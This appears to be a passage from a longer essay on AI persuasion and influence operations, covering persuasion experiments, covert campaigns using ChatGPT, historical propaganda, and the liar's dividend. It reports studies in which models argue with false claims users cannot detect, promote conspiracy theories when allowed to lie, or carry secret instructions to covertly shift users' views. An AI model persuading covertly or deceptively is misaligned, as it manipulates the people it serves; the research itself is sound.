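Experiments with AI have the comparison groups that wartime offices lacked. In an early example, *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues tested 8,221 Americans with articles from real covert campaigns and articles making the same claims written by GPT-3, a now outdated model from 2020. GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals: about 24 per cent of people who had read neither version agreed with the claims, compared with 47 per cent of those who had read the original propaganda and 44 per cent of those who had read GPT-3's version.

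Newer AI models now persuade better than skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants gave their view on a British policy question, exchanged messages with a person or an AI model without being told which, and gave their view again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI model.

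The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the questions, had paid time to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Their effect (percentage points) | AI's lead over them |
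|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from an online persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have said in their place. They wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but any gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

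When the researchers limited the models to human message length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. Without those limits, the models averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write a message. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. As in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg's team, the conditions with more claims were more persuasive. Participants were almost entirely unable to tell when those claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had practically no relationship to whether participants thought their partner had made things up.

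The fourth experiment measured behaviour. After a conversation about Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI model increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away a bonus is a real but small decision, and the result does not show that a model could change how people vote.

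Most of these effects wore off. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI's remaining effect suggests that people were not merely telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. The effect on donations had disappeared after four and a half months.

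Other experiments have found similar persuasive power. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, in which models were asked to argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. Models allowed to lie could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. When participants then wrote mock social media posts, the conversations that promoted the theory made little difference to what they wrote, while those that debunked it improved their posts a good deal. People can apparently find a theory more plausible without becoming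 more inclined to share it.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of arguments people had not asked for. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had the ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

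The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two possible answers, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Those points measure the share of people choosing a side, so the 21 cannot be compared directly with the points on a 0 to 100 scale in the other experiments. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make its users sit through a debate.

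Even a small effect can matter if it reaches many people. If a chatbot with ten million users moved 1 per cent of them, it would change 100,000 minds. To match that with openly persuasive conversations that each had a 21-point effect, an operator would have to recruit about 480,000 people. Very few operators could do that, and only a handful of companies have ten million users. The experiment also concerned one economic policy, which many people seldom discuss with a chatbot. A covert instruction about products might have far more opportunities to take effect. The chatbots in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop shifted choices strongly in a single conversation, because people had come to choose a book.

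### How far real operations spread

The investigator Ben Nimmo devised the Breakout Scale in 2020. Category One is for material that stays in one community on one platform. Higher categories cover material that spreads between platforms and into the news media, up to Category Six, which is for operations that provoke a policy response or a call to violence. Anthropic used the scale to rate eight of the nine operations in its September 2026 report.

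| Category | Operations |
|---|---|
| One | Political posts in Kenya |
| Two | LKM's news sites; the Malaysian election platform; the Iranian opposition network |
| Three | Iranian state institutions; the UAE-linked campaign; false news in Bangladesh |
| Four | Radio in the Central African Republic |
| Not rated | Editors at Russian state media |

Most of the material drew little or no response from real people. State media outlets that already had audiences reached the most real people, through radio and television. The top rating therefore reflects who owned the transmitters more than how good the scripts were. The scale does not measure whether anyone believed the material.

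OpenAI's investigations found similar figures. One Russian-origin operation ran an outlet called Newstop Africa, whose X account had 172 followers in August 2025 and never got more than four reposts on any post. Its YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views for 50 videos, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared or cited them. Posts by the Chinese operators who posed as Americans worried about data centres did not spread beyond the operators' own accounts either, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). A Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to invent a research institute and listed real experts who had never agreed to join it, but its posts still reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

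These reports leave out operations that run on downloaded models, and AI companies have some interest in saying they stopped the others in time. But independent evidence from before the AI period also gives little sign that such operations persuade people. Gregory Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers from about 1,500 Americans to what appeared in their Twitter feeds during the 2016 election. One per cent of users accounted for 70 per cent of exposure to the Internet Research Agency's accounts, and these users were mostly strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

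The best evidence that a covert campaign can get attention comes from a study of Storm-1516. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University describe how they studied 11 stories the campaign had invented about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had previously written "Cartier" and "Zelensky" in the same post, so the researchers could count the posts on X that contained both words and compare them with all posts about him. In the week after a story appeared, it accounted for an average of 8 per cent of posts about him on X.

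Linvill thinks the campaign aims to change what people talk about, and that politicians may then mistake the talk for public opinion. Eight per cent is a large share, but the count includes people who repeated a story to mock or refute it. The 11 stories were also well documented, so they may have been among the campaign's more successful ones. The campaign found readers by placing each story with influencers whose followers were already inclined to believe it, rather than by relying on websites.

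### Attention and distribution

The experiments and the field evidence are easier to reconcile if persuasion has two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow this distinction from the political scientist John Zaller in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Most AI experiments pay people about £12 an hour to read the messages, so they measure only acceptance. A fake account with 172 followers fails at the first step, however well a model writes its posts.

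The cost figures from that work suggest how much the first step matters. A model can write an argument for almost nothing. But once the price of reaching people is included, persuading one voter with a chatbot costs between $48 and $75, compared with about $100 by ordinary campaigning, according to Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. That saving is useful to a campaign but modest given how little the writing costs.

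An AI's persuasiveness also depends on the format. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI's lead over expert humans came from long, fast replies packed with claims, in conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The Kenyan operator's posts and the comments from LKM's 250 accounts were too short for that. Without that advantage, a model writing social media posts may be about as persuasive as a good debater, which is still remarkable for something so cheap.

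Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that persuasive power in experiments has not translated into real-world persuasion at all. He points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so the results ought to be visible. The lack of visible results is good evidence against very large effects but weaker evidence against small ones, because nobody looking at an election result could distinguish a 1-point shift caused by a chatbot from shifts with other causes.

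The position could also change quickly if operators found better distribution, and two cases from October 2026 show how they might. In one, Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Linvill as saying that legitimate outlets published some of them. The method was the Information Research Department's, except that the contacts were invented, and it gave the operation readers that LKM's invented newsrooms never had.

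In the other case, the false story spread without an editor's help. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused James Talarico, a candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated the video's falsehoods to users. Most influence operations fail to get people's attention, but a planted story that gets into an assistant's answer already has the attention of the user who asked about the candidate.

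### After the First World War

Exposing propaganda could damage the credibility of the propagandist or of other people. In the 1920s, books such as Harold Lasswell's *Propaganda Technique in the World War* (1927) and Ponsonby's collection of wartime falsehoods led readers to think they had been talked into the war. In 1937, about 70 per cent of Americans polled by Gallup said that entering it had been a mistake.

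The exposure of propaganda was only one possible cause of this. The peace had also disappointed people, the Allies had not repaid their debts, and the Depression had made foreign commitments unpopular. Opinion then turned back, although nothing new had come out in the propagandists' favour. By the end of 1940, after the fall of France, only about 40 per cent still called it a mistake. Disillusion with wartime propaganda was real, but it seems to have faded fairly quickly when events changed.

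The most serious charge against the false atrocity stories is that they made people disbelieve the Holocaust while it was happening. One senior official is on record reasoning this way. In August 1943, Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, argued against publicly endorsing reports that the Germans were killing Poles in gas chambers. The reports reminded him of the corpse factory story, which he called "a grotesque lie" that had led people to dismiss true accounts of German crimes. He added that the Political Warfare Executive had itself spread gas chamber stories as rumours, without believing them.

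The gas chambers existed, and the Germans were murdering people in them as he wrote. A propaganda office had told the truth by accident, but an official who knew where its rumours came from had one more reason to doubt them. The damage continued after the war, when the Holocaust denier David Irving claimed that British propagandists had invented the gas chambers. He lost a libel case in London in 2000, and the judge found that he had persistently misrepresented the evidence.

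Historians disagree about how much the old stories mattered overall. Walter Laqueur and Deborah Lipstadt both think the memory of 1914 to 1918 played a real part in the disbelief. David Wyman, in *The Abandonment of the Jews* (1984), puts much more weight on antisemitism and official indifference. In the same minute, Cavendish-Bentinck accepted that Germany meant to destroy all Jews who were unfit for labour, so he doubted the method more than the crime. The Allied governments had publicly condemned the extermination eight months earlier, in December 1942. In July 1941, guidance from Britain's Ministry of Information had told staff to use horror stories only about indisputably innocent people, and it excluded Jews from that description out of prejudice, not because of the corpse factory story.

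In a Gallup poll of January 1943, 47 per cent of Americans believed a report that two million Jews had been killed and 29 per cent thought it was only a rumour, but nobody asked the doubters why. The corpse factory story probably gave some officials and editors a respectable reason for their disbelief, which also had other sources. The evidence does not show how many people would have believed the reports without it.

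### Who pays for exposure

In 2011, Pakistanis learned that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover in its search for Osama bin Laden, and the Taliban used the news to discredit vaccines. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann, 2022) compares vaccination rates across districts before and after the disclosure. Rates fell most where Islamist parties had more support, and where people were therefore readiest to listen to the Taliban. The harm fell on people who had no part in the deception: children missed their vaccinations, and health workers lost the trust of parents. The Taliban's campaign caused part of this harm, but the CIA's deception had given the Taliban a true story to use.

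The organisations responsible for the deception have often survived its exposure. The public relations firm Bell Pottinger collapsed within days of its expulsion in 2017 because its clients could leave at once, but Hill and Knowlton remained in business after Nayirah's identity came out. Congress openly took over Radio Free Europe's funding, and the station kept broadcasting. Researchers have described Storm-1516 in public for years, yet it was still releasing new stories in late 2026, according to Linvill. Exposure works best against someone who needs to be believed again under the same name, and most of the AI operations so far have used disposable names.

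Corrections and advance warnings can both counter persuasion. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, a later correction reversed the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed one of 60 British policy questions with a chatbot, and some were told beforehand that it was meant to persuade them. This warning reduced persuasion on all 60 questions, by an estimated 2 points even where it helped least, while a simpler label did little. People can evidently use information about a speaker's purpose, but a correction has to reach the same people as the original claim.

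### The liar's dividend

Once the public knows that fakes are common, a person caught doing something wrong can say that the evidence is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend.

Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) tested the idea in *The Liar's Dividend*, with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched reports of real scandals involving politicians, followed by a response the researchers had written. In some responses, the politician falsely called the story misinformation, either by stressing that nobody can know what is true any more or by blaming opponents for a smear. Both versions won back support, including from people in the other party, and worked better than an apology or silence.

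The false denial worked against written reports but largely failed against video. It also left general trust in the media unchanged, so a single lie of this kind does not seem to do wider damage. However, the experiments took place before convincing AI-generated video was common, so participants had more reason to believe what they saw on a screen than a voter does today.

That voter can't easily settle the matter by asking a chatbot either. Ahmed reports that when the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested popular AI chatbots between February and August 2026, most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves. So if a politician calls a genuine recording fake, the voter's chatbot may be unable to show that he is wrong.
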